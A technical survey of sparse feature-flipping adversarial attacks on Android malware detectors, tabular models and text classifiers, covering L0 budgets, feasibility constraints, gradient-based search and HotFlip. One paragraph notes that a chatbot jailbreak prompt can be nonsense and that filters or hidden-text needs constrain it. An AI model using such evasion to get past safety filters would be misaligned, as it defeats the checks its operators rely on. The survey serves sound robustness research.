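# Sparse feature-flipping attacks on discrete inputs: malware, tabular and token data

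## What is a feature-flipping attack, and why count the changed features?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as malicious or harmless, or spam or legitimate. A feature-flipping attack is an attempt to change a classifier's answer by replacing a small number of discrete values in its input. Discrete values come from a fixed list, such as yes and no, the categories on a form, or the words of a vocabulary, with nothing in between. An attacker trying to mislead an image classifier can brighten every pixel by an amount too small to see. But an app either requests a permission or does not, so an attacker cannot change that value slightly. The natural measure of a feature-flipping attack is therefore the number of values changed.

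### Apps, credit applications and sentences

Android malware detectors are the simplest example. Many of them rely on Drebin, a method published in 2014 that inspects an app's files without running the app and lists the requested permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses it finds there as strings. As Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe in *More Is Never Less*, a detector then converts the list into a binary vector with one coordinate for each string in a vocabulary, set to 1 if the app contains that string. For example, a vocabulary might have four entries: send text messages, use the camera, open a network connection, and read the contact list. An app with only the first and third becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). Real vectors are far longer and consist almost entirely of zeros. Those in the training data for a 2025 competition in robust malware detection have 1,461,078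 coordinates (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025, *DeepTrust*).

A credit application is a row in a table, and each column is a field. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, gives the example of a bank loan. Marital status and employment type are categories, income is a number, and the entry for previous loans may be missing. A row might read (married, salaried, 42,000, none).

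A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, "the film was dull" has four tokens, and an attacker might replace "dull" with "slow".

Each of these changes, whether switching a binary feature, giving a field another value or replacing a token, is one flip. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an input as n positions, each holding one of d allowed values, which covers all three cases. For the app vector, d is 2. For a sentence, d is the size of the vocabulary, or the number of synonyms if the attacker has to preserve the meaning.

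### Two forms of the attack problem

An adversarial example is a changed input x′ that stays close to the original input x but that the classifier f gets wrong, so that f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct class of x. For discrete inputs, closeness usually means that x′ and x differ in few positions. The number of differing positions is called the L0 distance, written ‖x′ − x‖₀, or the Hamming distance.

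One form of the problem looks for the fewest flips that change the prediction:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ subject to f(x′) ≠ y and x′ ∈ S(x)

Here S(x) stands for the changed inputs open to the attacker, which practical constraints usually make a small part of all conceivable ones. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, state the problem this way for malware vectors, with "benign" as the answer the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues state the other form, in which the attacker has a budget of k flips and does as much damage as the budget allows:

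maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k and x′ ∈ S(x)

L is the loss, which grows as the model's confidence in the correct class falls. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, calls the two families minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks.

The two forms are closely related. If the smallest change that gets an app past a detector is seven flips, a budget of seven is enough and a budget of six is not. Anyone who knows the minimum for every input in a test set can work out the model's accuracy under attack at any budget chosen afterwards. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) claims this as an advantage of minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack gives the answer for only one value of k. It also maximizes loss, and the greatest loss within k flips may not be enough to cause a wrong answer.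 With three or more classes, the input with the greatest loss can even be classified correctly while another input within the same budget is misclassified.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for either form, since there are about 167 billion ways to choose three features out of 10,000. Researchers mostly use search methods that find good solutions without proving them optimal, so the number of flips an attack used is only an upper bound on the minimum needed.

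### Other distances on binary vectors

Work on images usually measures an attack by other norms. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. On images these describe quite different attacks, and Cinà and colleagues order them from L0, which yields sparse changes, to L∞, which yields dense ones. On binary vectors most of the difference disappears, because every coordinate that changes at all changes by exactly 1. For k flips,

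L1 = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = k, L2 = √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √k, L∞ = 1

| Flips (k) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The L1 norm thus equals the flip count, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write their limit of "at most k features" as an L1 bound. The squared L2 norm also equals the flip count. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) uses this identity for models that take binary features attached to the nodes of a network as input. The unsquared L2 norm is the square root of the flip count, which can mislead because a rise from 5 to 10 means four times as many flips, from 25 to 100.

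For binary features, the L∞ norm indicates only whether anything changed, so no L∞ budget can permit a few flips and forbid many. A typical budget for images is 8/255, which lets every pixel move by about 3% of its range. Flipping a binary feature changes it by 1, so any budget below 1 rules out every flip, and every classifier would appear perfectly robust. A budget of exactly 1 lets the attacker reach all 2^d binary vectors of length d.

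These identities hold only when every feature is 0 or 1, but many search methods temporarily allow fractional values. If an attack moves 100 features by 0.1 each, the L2 distance is 1, the same as for one flip, but rounding returns every feature to its original value. Mafi and colleagues knowingly accept this mismatch and replace the flip budget with an L2 budget because it makes their problem solvable in closed form. Their optimum is an upper bound on the damage that real flips can do.

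Xu and colleagues call a limit on the number of changed features the most intuitive one for categorical data, and compare it with a genetic sequence in which only a few nucleotides mutate. Each change is also likely to have some disadvantage for the attacker, but some changes are worse than others. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, account for this by giving each feature its own weight. For example, a spammer loses more by deleting the product's name from an advertisement than by deleting most other words. A small number of changes can still alter the meaning substantially, as when a single flip replaces "now" with "not".

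### Counting fields in a table

Most models need numeric inputs, so engineers usually convert categories such as "salaried" into numbers by one-hot encoding, which turns a field with three possible values into three coordinates, one set to 1 and the others to 0. Suppose salaried is (0, 1, 0) and self-employed is (1, 0, 0). Switching the applicant's employment type from one to the other changes one answer on the form but two coordinates, so the distance between the vectors is 2 in L0 and √2 in L2.

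A budget counted in coordinates would therefore permit half as many category changes as it seems to, and a budget of one would permit none. An attacker who flips a single coordinate of (0, 1, 0) gets either (0, 0, 0), an applicant with no employment type, or a vector such as (1, 1, 0), an applicant with two. Attacks that ignore the encoding do produce invalid rows. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) points out that the coordinates of a valid categorical field must sum to 1, and reports adversarial samples with values as high as 247,739 in a field called State. It is more sensible to count each changed field once, however many coordinates encode it.

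The same rule applies to text, where replacing a token counts as one flip even though it changes two coordinates of a one-hot vector as long as the vocabulary. A word may consist of several tokens, so the number of changed words can differ from the number of changed tokens. Hamming distance compares sequences position by position, so inserting a word at the start shifts everything after it and can make all those positions count as changed. Studies that allow insertions therefore have to count edits instead.

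Numerical fields are harder to handle because they can change by small amounts. A pure count treats an income raised by one euro the same as an income raised tenfold. The L2 norm distinguishes the two, but it can give a change of category far more weight than a numerical change. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, observe that a change of category always produces a large, fixed L2 distance, while an attack on a numerical field can often succeed with a much smaller one. If income is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.05 has an L2 size of 0.05, while the change of employment type has an L2 size of 1.41, about 28 times as large.

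An attack that keeps L2 distance small tends to leave categorical fields unchanged. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports this pattern in three datasets with both numerical and categorical fields. Four standard attacks from image research changed mainly the numerical fields and made minimal or no changes to the categorical ones. A model's resistance to such attacks is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to flips. For mixed tables, it seems better to report the number of changed fields and the size of the numerical changes separately, as *TabAttackBench* does under the names sparsity and proximity. The counts are still hard to compare across datasets, because three changed fields are a much larger share of ten than of two hundred.

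### Access and measures of success

How few flips an attacker needs depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how the loss responds to each feature. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi assume white-box access to test defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the outputs. If the output includes a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a flip helped even when the label stays the same. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack on tabular models that uses only labels. In that setting, the attacker can't tell a flip that brings the input nearer to a wrong answer from a useless one until the label changes.

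In practice, the categories are not always distinct. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe a competition attacker that knows which features the detector uses and may query it for scores without limit, but does not know its parameters. They call the attack "gray-box" because the attacker has partial knowledge, though it is black-box if attacks are classified by whether the attacker has access to the parameters or only the outputs.

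The attack success rate is easily confused with the detection rate. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack, out of those it classified correctly before. The detection rate is the share of all malicious samples that the detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious apps, and an attack with a budget of ten flips gets 450 of those 900 past it. The attack success rate is 50%, but the detection rate under attack is 45% because it also includes the 100 apps that the detector missed before the attack. If those 100 stay undetected, the detection rate under attack equals the original detection rate multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

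Definitions vary between papers. Cinà and colleagues divide by all samples and count already misclassified inputs as successes at distance zero, which would give 55% in the same example. A detection rate should also be reported with a false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches all malware. The competition required entrants to flag fewer than 1% of benign apps.

A success rate is of little use unless the budget and the attack are also reported. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack evaded the malware defence PAD-SMA for 36.34% of samples with fewer than 10 changed features, for 89.79% with a budget of 50, and for 94.56% with no limit. In earlier tests, 15 other attacks, also with no limit, had left the defence's accuracy above 83.45% because they searched less effectively.

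### Origins in spam filtering

Attacks of this kind began with email. In 2004, Graham-Cumming proposed sending a filter thousands of messages padded with random words to learn which got through, and Dalvi and colleagues analysed a spammer with complete knowledge of the filter. The following year, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how many words typical of legitimate mail a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam delivered. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters add up a weight for each word present and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer with no access to the filter, who guessed good words by comparing public text collections with known spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. With label queries, the spammer needed only 29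 and 9 words, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum entropy filter therefore took fewer words to evade once the spammer could send queries, although it was the more accurate filter before the attack.

*Adversarial Learning*, by the same authors, defines the "minimal adversarial cost" as the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts as harmless. When features are yes/no and every change costs the same, finding that input means finding the fewest flips that get past the classifier. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers in this setting, an attacker who can only query labels can find a solution with at most twice the minimum number of flips, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. In experiments with a 23,000-word dictionary, the median solution changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. These medians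 exclude the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

The well-known work on adversarial images came after the good-word attack on spam filters. For the idea of adversarial examples, Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. Herzog and colleagues trace attacks that add harmless-looking features to malware back to the good-word attack. They point out that many current malware detectors still represent an app much as those spam filters represented a message, by recording which features are present.

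## Which flips can an attacker actually make?

An attacker can change an image almost freely, because each pixel can take any whole number from 0 to 255 and changing one leaves the others as they were. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives images as an example of a domain where attackers can set feature values as they like. Discrete inputs rarely offer that freedom. Malware stops working if it loses a vital component, an applicant for credit cannot change their date of birth, and a sentence with a random word in it may mean nothing.

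The feasible set S(x) contains the changed inputs that could exist and still serve the attacker's purpose. It excludes a row describing an applicant with no employment type, because no such applicant exists. It also excludes an app stripped of everything malicious, because the attacker would gain nothing from it, even though such an app could exist and a detector would be right to pass it.

Shrinking the feasible set can only raise the minimum number of flips. If every input in S₁ also belongs to a larger set S₂, then

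min {‖x′ − x‖₀ : x′ ∈ S₁, f(x′) ≠ y} ≥ min {‖x′ − x‖₀ : x′ ∈ S₂, f(x′) ≠ y}

because any input in S₁ that fools the classifier is available in S₂ as well. Suppose the shortest way past a detector is to remove one feature and add two, which takes three flips. An attacker who cannot remove features might need five additions instead, or might have no way past at all. For the same reason, the greatest loss within a fixed budget can only fall or stay the same.

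### Malware and the additive rule

Malware must still do its harm after it is modified, so most studies consider only additive attacks. Herzog and colleagues give the usual reason, that removing a component may break the malicious behaviour. On a binary vector, the rule is x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, so the attacker may change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0.

The rule is a simplification. For *StratDef*, a defence that switches between several detectors, Rashid and Such (2022) worked out which changes are possible in each of Drebin's eight feature families. They allowed additions and removals in four families, including network addresses, and only additions in three, including requested permissions. They allowed no direct change to the permissions an app actually uses, since those features depend on other families. Two of the eight families, application components and network addresses,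 accounted for 96.1% of the changes in the attacks they generated. For a dataset of Windows programs, they allowed only additions.

Herzog and colleagues leave feature removal out of their study, though they also accept that it is feasible. A detector that withstands every additive attack may therefore still fail against an attacker who can remove features.

### Four constraints on real objects

The additive rule applies to vectors, but an attacker has to produce an app. Pierazzi and colleagues call the vectors the feature space and the real objects the problem space. A feature extractor φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z), but for software there is generally no way to turn a vector back into an object. An attacker may know which vector would fool the detector but not how to build an app that has it, and such an app may not exist. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define feasibility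 by four constraints on the object itself.

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding content but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the changed object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues use a suite of tests. Two programs count as equivalent if they pass all the tests, which is weaker than a proof.
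- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is often hard to check without human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any cleaning that takes place before classification. If A is a cleaning step and z′ is the changed object, then A(z′) = z′.

An attack can meet some of these constraints but not others. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which added features only to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists what the app needs. The app kept its behaviour, but a defender could detect and discard permissions it never used. Calling an attack "realistic" is therefore not very informative unless its designers state which of the four constraints they checked.

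Studies that work only on vectors approximate these constraints with rules about features, but some constraints depend on properties that the vector does not record. For example, an attacker may want the changed program to be about as large as a typical harmless one, but a list of permissions and network addresses does not include the program's size.

### Side-effect features

An edit to a real object often changes more than the feature the attacker had in mind. If an attacker adds a call to a system function, the call needs valid parameters and may depend on other code, which can have features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that change for such reasons side-effect features. If δ is the intended change to the vector and η is the side effect, the new object has the vector

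φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature, and the code needed to add it also adds six others. This edit flips seven features in an app that has none of them, but only three in an app that already has four of the six extra features.

An edit can also cause no flips, because detectors usually have a coordinate only for strings in a fixed vocabulary. Herzog and colleagues found that a vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year of their dataset. Changes to the remaining strings would not change the vector.

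The attacker does not choose the side effects, so these may move the detector's score in either direction. Side effects cannot improve an attack that already reaches the most confident wrong answer the feature rules allow. If an attack only just crosses the decision boundary, side effects may strengthen or undo it, and the attacker generally cannot calculate which in advance.

This makes a flip budget an awkward limit for malware. The number of flips measures how far the feature vector moved, but it is a poor estimate of the attacker's effort, which depends on the edits. A single edit might use up a budget of ten flips. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the change in feature space matters less once the attacker works on real objects.

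### Tables

Many constraints on tabular data can be written as exact rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, describes the main types. Some fields, such as blood group or date of birth, are immutable, and others are impractical for an attacker to change. Some fields accept only certain values. An age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a category has to come from a fixed list. Any one-hot codes must also be valid.

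Attack designers can enforce these rules by excluding immutable fields and rounding everything else to the nearest valid value, but a few cases are awkward. For example, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* points out that an all-zero code can be legitimate if an engineer has dropped one category's column from the input. The paper's evaluation tool, AURORA, treats all such codes as invalid because an attack cannot distinguish a dropped category from a missing one.

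Relations between fields are harder to handle because changing one field may force a change in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Suppose a bank's model rejects the following applicant but would approve them if their credit card debt were 2,000.

| Row | Mortgage debt | Card debt | Total debt | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
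| Original | 150,000 | 12,000 | 162,000 | Yes |
| Card debt changed | 150,000 | 2,000 | 162,000 | No, the parts add up to 152,000 |
| Card debt and total changed | 150,000 | 2,000 | 152,000 | Yes |
| Card and mortgage debt changed | 160,000 | 2,000 | 162,000 | Yes |

No single flip among these three fields is valid, so the attack needs at least two, although an attack that ignored the sum would report one. An attacker with a budget of one flip therefore can't change any of the three. The second flip may also make the attack less effective, because it changes the total or the mortgage debt, which the model also uses. If the bank calculates the total itself, the applicant misstates one number and the bank's software changes the total as a side effect, as also happens in malware.

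Other relations force a second change only in some rows. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), a paper on generating realistic tables, uses a housing dataset with the rule that a house in ZIP code 98004 or 98005 must cost more than 400,000 dollars. In the neighbouring codes 98006 to 98008, the minimum is 225,000. Changing a 350,000-dollar house's ZIP code from 98006 to 98004 also requires raising its price, whereas a 500,000-dollar house needs no other change. This rule is less certain than the debt rule, which holds by definition because a total equals the sum of its parts. An unusually cheap house in 98004 is possible, but an attack that obeys the rule would never produce one.

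Researchers disagree about whether a changed row must also keep its meaning, in the sense that the correct answer stays the same. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a single flip, but Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a bank would then probably be right to refuse the loan. They also report that Kireev and colleagues consider this requirement unsuitable for tabular data, because a feasible change that gets the adversary what they want is a threat even if the correct answer has changed.

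The objection is persuasive when the attacker's gain is what matters, but it obscures the difference between deceiving a model and meeting its conditions. An applicant who really pays off 10,000 of card debt may deserve the loan, while one who only claims to have paid it off has exploited the model. Both applicants produce the same row of data, so no rule about field values can distinguish them.

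### Text

An attacker can put any word in any position in a text, so the limits depend mostly on what a reader will accept. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks that change individual tokens, reports that unrestricted replacement is the most effective method. Researchers usually avoid it because it is likely to break the grammar and lose the original meaning. They try to preserve meaning, grammar and fluency, but an edit can keep one and lose another. Changing "the film was dull" to "the film was brilliant" leaves a fluent, grammatical sentence that means the opposite. Changing it to "the film were dull" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar.

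No exact test shows whether a substitution preserves meaning. Some attacks take synonyms from a dictionary, which often doesn't show which sense of a word the writer intended. Others represent words as points in a space and pick nearby ones, but words from similar contexts lie close together, including opposites such as "fast" and "slow". An attack can also compare numerical representations of the whole original and altered documents and reject a change if their similarity falls below a threshold. Roth and colleagues conclude that automatic measures of similarity are not yet close to human judgement, which is why some researchers ask people to check the substitutions.

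Grammar software can detect many mistakes, but correct grammar isn't always the right requirement. Roth and colleagues mention an attack that imitates non-native speakers of English, whose errors a grammar checker would reject. To keep the text fluent, an attacker can use a language model to find words that fit the context. This usually produces better replacements than a fixed list of synonyms, though a word that fits may not mean the same as the original.

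The feasible set for text therefore has no sharp boundary. Looser constraints allow more attacks to succeed but make the text worse, so two studies can report different success rates for the same model because they chose different thresholds. Grammar can also force a second flip, as relations between columns do in tables. For example, replacing "dull" with "uneven" in "a dull film" requires changing "a" to "an".

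A prompt to a language model may not have any of these limits. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot writes the whole prompt and doesn't have to preserve anyone else's message, so the prompt can be nonsense as long as it gets the answer. This attacker is almost as free as one who changes the pixels of an image. They are limited again if a filter blocks strange-looking prompts, or if they have to hide the text in a document that other people will read.

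| Domain | Changes usually allowed | What the attacker must preserve | How exactly researchers can check it | Can one change force others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Any pixel, any value from 0 to 255 | What a person sees | Exact for the range, approximate for appearance | No |
| Malware | Added features | Malicious behaviour and a plausible program | Tests for behaviour, often human judgement for plausibility | Yes, through side-effect features |
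| Tables | Mutable fields, permitted values | Valid codes and relations between fields | Exact if the rules are correct and complete | Yes, through relations |
| Text | Replacement words that pass chosen filters | Meaning, grammar and fluency | Approximate | Sometimes, through grammar |

### How often studies of tables ignore feasibility

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of their 53 studies address feasibility, eight ignore it, and one mentions it only as future work. A study counts as addressing feasibility even if it enforces just one type of rule. Structural rules, which cover permitted values and valid codes, appear in 38 studies, immutable fields in 33, and relations between fields in 28. Only 13 studies, about a quarter, enforce all three. The review covers only papers that propose a new attack. Papers that test models with existing attacks could ignore feasibility more often,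 because many of those attacks come from image research.

Relations between fields are the least common constraint and probably the hardest to get right. In 19 studies, the attack enforces explicit rules, which researchers mostly wrote by hand. If the list of rules is incomplete, some invalid rows will pass. Thirteen studies enforce relations only implicitly, mostly with a generative model, which learns from real rows how to produce new ones, in the hope that it will also learn the relations.

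Dyrmishi and colleagues doubt that it will, citing a finding that up to 99% of generated samples violate feasibility constraints. They credit this figure to Stoian and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), which examined ordinary synthetic data, not adversarial attacks. Stoian and colleagues trained generative models on real tables and checked the output against known rules, for example that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level must exceed the minimum. One model, TableGAN, often broke even this rule. The figure is a good reason to distrust attacks that leave feasibility to a generative model, but it does not mean that 99% of adversarial examples for tables are invalid.

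The measure is also strict. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes the violation rate as the percentage of samples that break at least one rule. If a table has 30 rules and each row has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one, the rate is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, although the average row obeys 27 of the 30. A high rate shows that few rows are fully valid, but the invalid rows may be only slightly wrong, and a repair step might fix many of them. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, standard generative models broke the rules very often, while models with an added layer that enforces the rules never did.

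The review says that ignoring feasibility often produces unrealistic examples, but does not measure the effect on success rates. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* measures this effect for one model, which classifies network traffic from two numerical and two categorical fields. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records when it could use any values. When AURORA rounded the values and repaired the category codes, the figure fell to 42.9%. The success rate of Boundary Attack, another image attack, fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

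AURORA also multiplies each rate by a factor that shrinks as the changed rows move further from the originals, with a penalty for invalid codes. This reduces HopSkipJump's 81.8% to 0.12%, because the typical distance was more than 36 times the tool's limit for a plausible change. The 0.12% is a score that depends on the chosen formula, not the share of attacks that were valid.

A2PM, an attack that keeps to valid patterns in the data, changed 89.2% of the predictions, more than HopSkipJump did with no rules, so the results do not show that feasibility rules make this model safe. The rules can't add successful inputs, but a better search can find more of them. AURORA repairs rows only after HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack have finished, so a version that followed the rules at every step might do better than 42.9%.

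Ignoring feasibility can therefore make a model look either weaker or more robust than it is. The raw success rate for HopSkipJump is too high because it counts impossible records. But testing only the unrestricted image attacks and then discounting the invalid results gives the model a worst-case robustness score of 73 out of 100, compared with 13 with the constrained attacks and A2PM. The experiment covers one model and doesn't check relations between fields, so the gaps may differ in size on other tables.

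### Are attacks on feature vectors informative?

Many studies change only feature vectors and never produce a real object, and researchers disagree about how much such results are worth. One view is that they provide a useful worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if an attack in feature space also succeeds under the corresponding rules. So if no permitted vector fools the detector, no real app can either, and a defender can establish this without building any apps.

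The argument depends on the feature rules permitting everything a real attacker can do. An analysis that only allows adding features may miss the worst case if the attacker can also remove them, as may a budget of ten flips if a real edit can cause twenty. The argument also requires proof that no attack exists, because a poor search can miss one.

The opposing view is that feature-space success rates misrepresent real risk. Herzog and colleagues call such attacks only a theoretical upper bound, because an arbitrary vector need not correspond to a working app, and they test their own detector by modifying apps instead. An attack that always succeeds in feature space could have a real success rate of zero. Feature-space rates can also rank models wrongly. A credit model that relies heavily on date of birth will look fragile if the attack may alter that field, even though an applicant may have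 no way to exploit the weakness.

Both views are consistent with the proof, which rules out real attacks when feature-space attacks are impossible. It does not show that a real attack exists whenever a feature-space attack does. Pierazzi and colleagues show that success in feature space guarantees a real attack if the attacker can also produce every permitted vector, which is roughly true for images but has to be tested for malware. They tested it on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, using only additions, against a Drebin classifier and a version hardened to make attackers change more features. According to Herzog and colleagues, the method found an evasive variant of every malware sample in all four configurations. The four constraints made the attack harder to construct but did not protect either detector.

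## How does an attacker choose which features to flip?

Once an attacker knows which flips are possible, they must find a small set that changes the prediction. There are usually too many sets to check them all. How much of the search an attacker can skip depends mainly on whether the effect of one flip depends on the others.

### Linear detectors

In a linear detector, each flip has the same effect whatever else is present. The detector adds up a weight for every feature an app contains, as the early spam filters did for words:

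s(x) = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here c is a constant, and the detector flags the app as malicious if s(x) is at least 0. Adding feature i changes the score by exactly wᵢ.

Suppose an app scores 3.0 and the attacker can add six features, with weights −1.4, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.3. Adding them in that order takes the score to 1.6, 0.7, then −0.1, so three flips get the app past the detector. Two flips are not enough, because the two most negative weights add up to only −2.3. In general, the k most negative weights give the largest reduction that k additions can achieve, so if they are not enough, no other k additions are. When all additions are equally easy to make, an attacker who knows the weights only has to sort them.

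If the attacker cannot add the first feature, adding the next four lowers the score only to 0.2, so the attacker needs all five remaining features to reach −0.1. The attacker would also need at least five features if the same total weight were spread evenly over all six, at −0.75 each. One kind of defence is based on spreading the weight this way.

Sorting stops working when some flips take more effort than others. Suppose an app scores 1.0, and the attacker can add feature A, which has weight −0.9 and takes 2 units of effort, or feature B, which has weight −1.1 and takes 3. A reduces the score more per unit of effort but leaves it at 0.1, so an attacker who starts with A must add B too, for a total of 5 units. Adding B alone would have taken only 3. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The problem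 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### Estimating the effect of a flip from the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate a temporary one. If the score s is differentiable, a small change δ to the input has approximately this effect:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + δ₁ ∂s/∂x₁ + … + δ_d ∂s/∂x_d

Flipping binary feature i changes xᵢ by 1 − 2xᵢ, which is +1 if the feature was absent and −1 if it was present. Every other δ is zero, so

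change in score from flipping i ≈ (1 − 2xᵢ) ∂s/∂xᵢ

Adding an absent feature with a partial derivative of −0.8 should lower the score by about 0.8, and removing a present feature with a derivative of 0.5 should lower it by about 0.5. In an additive attack, the attacker adds the absent feature with the most negative derivative. For a linear detector, the derivatives are the weights, and the estimated change in score is exact.

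This method is fast because one backward pass, the calculation that also supplies the derivatives for training, gives the estimates for all features at once. Measuring the effects directly would take one run of the model per flip, or more than a million runs for the longest Android vectors described earlier.

The formula's weakness is that it is meant for small changes, and a flip is the largest change a binary feature can undergo. Suppose the score is 1 − 4 max(0, a − 0.5), where a is a binary feature that the app lacks. The slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect of adding a is zero, but adding it actually lowers the score from 1 to −1. Functions of this shape, flat up to a threshold and then sloped, are standard components of neural networks. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives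 them as one reason why purely gradient-based attacks on text perform poorly. Another reason is that even synonyms can lie far apart in the space where the model represents words.

Roth and colleagues point out that the gradient estimate of a flip's effect assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the input and that the other features stay fixed. They think neither assumption usually holds, though attacks that rely on the estimate usually succeed anyway. They describe a compromise in which the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising flips, then runs the model on each one to measure the true change in loss. This corrects many of the errors within the shortlist, but it cannot recover a good flip that was left off it.

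### HotFlip and text

For text, the attacker has to choose both a position and a replacement. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If e_a is the embedding of the present token and e_b that of the replacement, the estimated change in the loss L is

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, "dull" is (1, 1), and the gradient at its position is (0.5, −1). Replacing it with "slow", at (1, 0.2), changes the embedding by (0, −0.8) and should raise the loss by 0.8. Replacing it with "tedious", at (0.8, 1.1), should lower the loss by 0.2. The attacker calculates this product for every permitted replacement at every position and takes the largest.

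*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It writes the estimate as the partial derivative for the new character's coordinate in the one-hot vector minus the partial derivative for the old character's. The two forms are equal when the model looks up embeddings by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single flips, and HotFlip ranks them all with one forward and one backward pass.

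HotFlip uses beam search to choose several flips. After each step, it keeps the b most promising partly changed texts, recalculates the gradient for each, and extends them by another flip. Greedy search is the special case where b is 1. The number of passes through the model grows with b times the number of flips, regardless of the length of the text or the size of the alphabet. Measuring each flip directly would multiply the number of passes by both the text length and the alphabet size.

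Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They let it change up to 10% of the characters, as long as no altered word became another real word. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made the classifier switch its label for a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. With a beam of ten, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. It could also make the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong answer for more than 90% of the texts. Greedy search did worse, especially when the attacker wanted a confident mistake, which suggests that the best first flip was often not part of the best combination.

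The method also works on whole words, but the feasible set becomes much smaller. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by one with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two flips, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. *OutFlip* (2021) uses the same estimate, with limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate sentences outside the range of requests a classifier should recognise.

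### Flips that work only in combination

Greedy search can fail even when the attacker measures every flip exactly. Suppose an app has none of the features a, b, c and d, the attacker can add any of them, and the detector's score is

s = 1 − 2ab − 0.6c − 0.3d

The product ab is 1 only if features a and b are both present. A detector could include this term if it treats the two features together as a sign of a legitimate app but gives neither any weight alone.

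| Features added | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Malicious |
| a | 1.0 | Malicious |
| b | 1.0 | Malicious |
| c | 0.4 | Malicious |
| d | 0.7 | Malicious |
| c and d | 0.1 | Malicious |
| a and b | −1.0 | Harmless |

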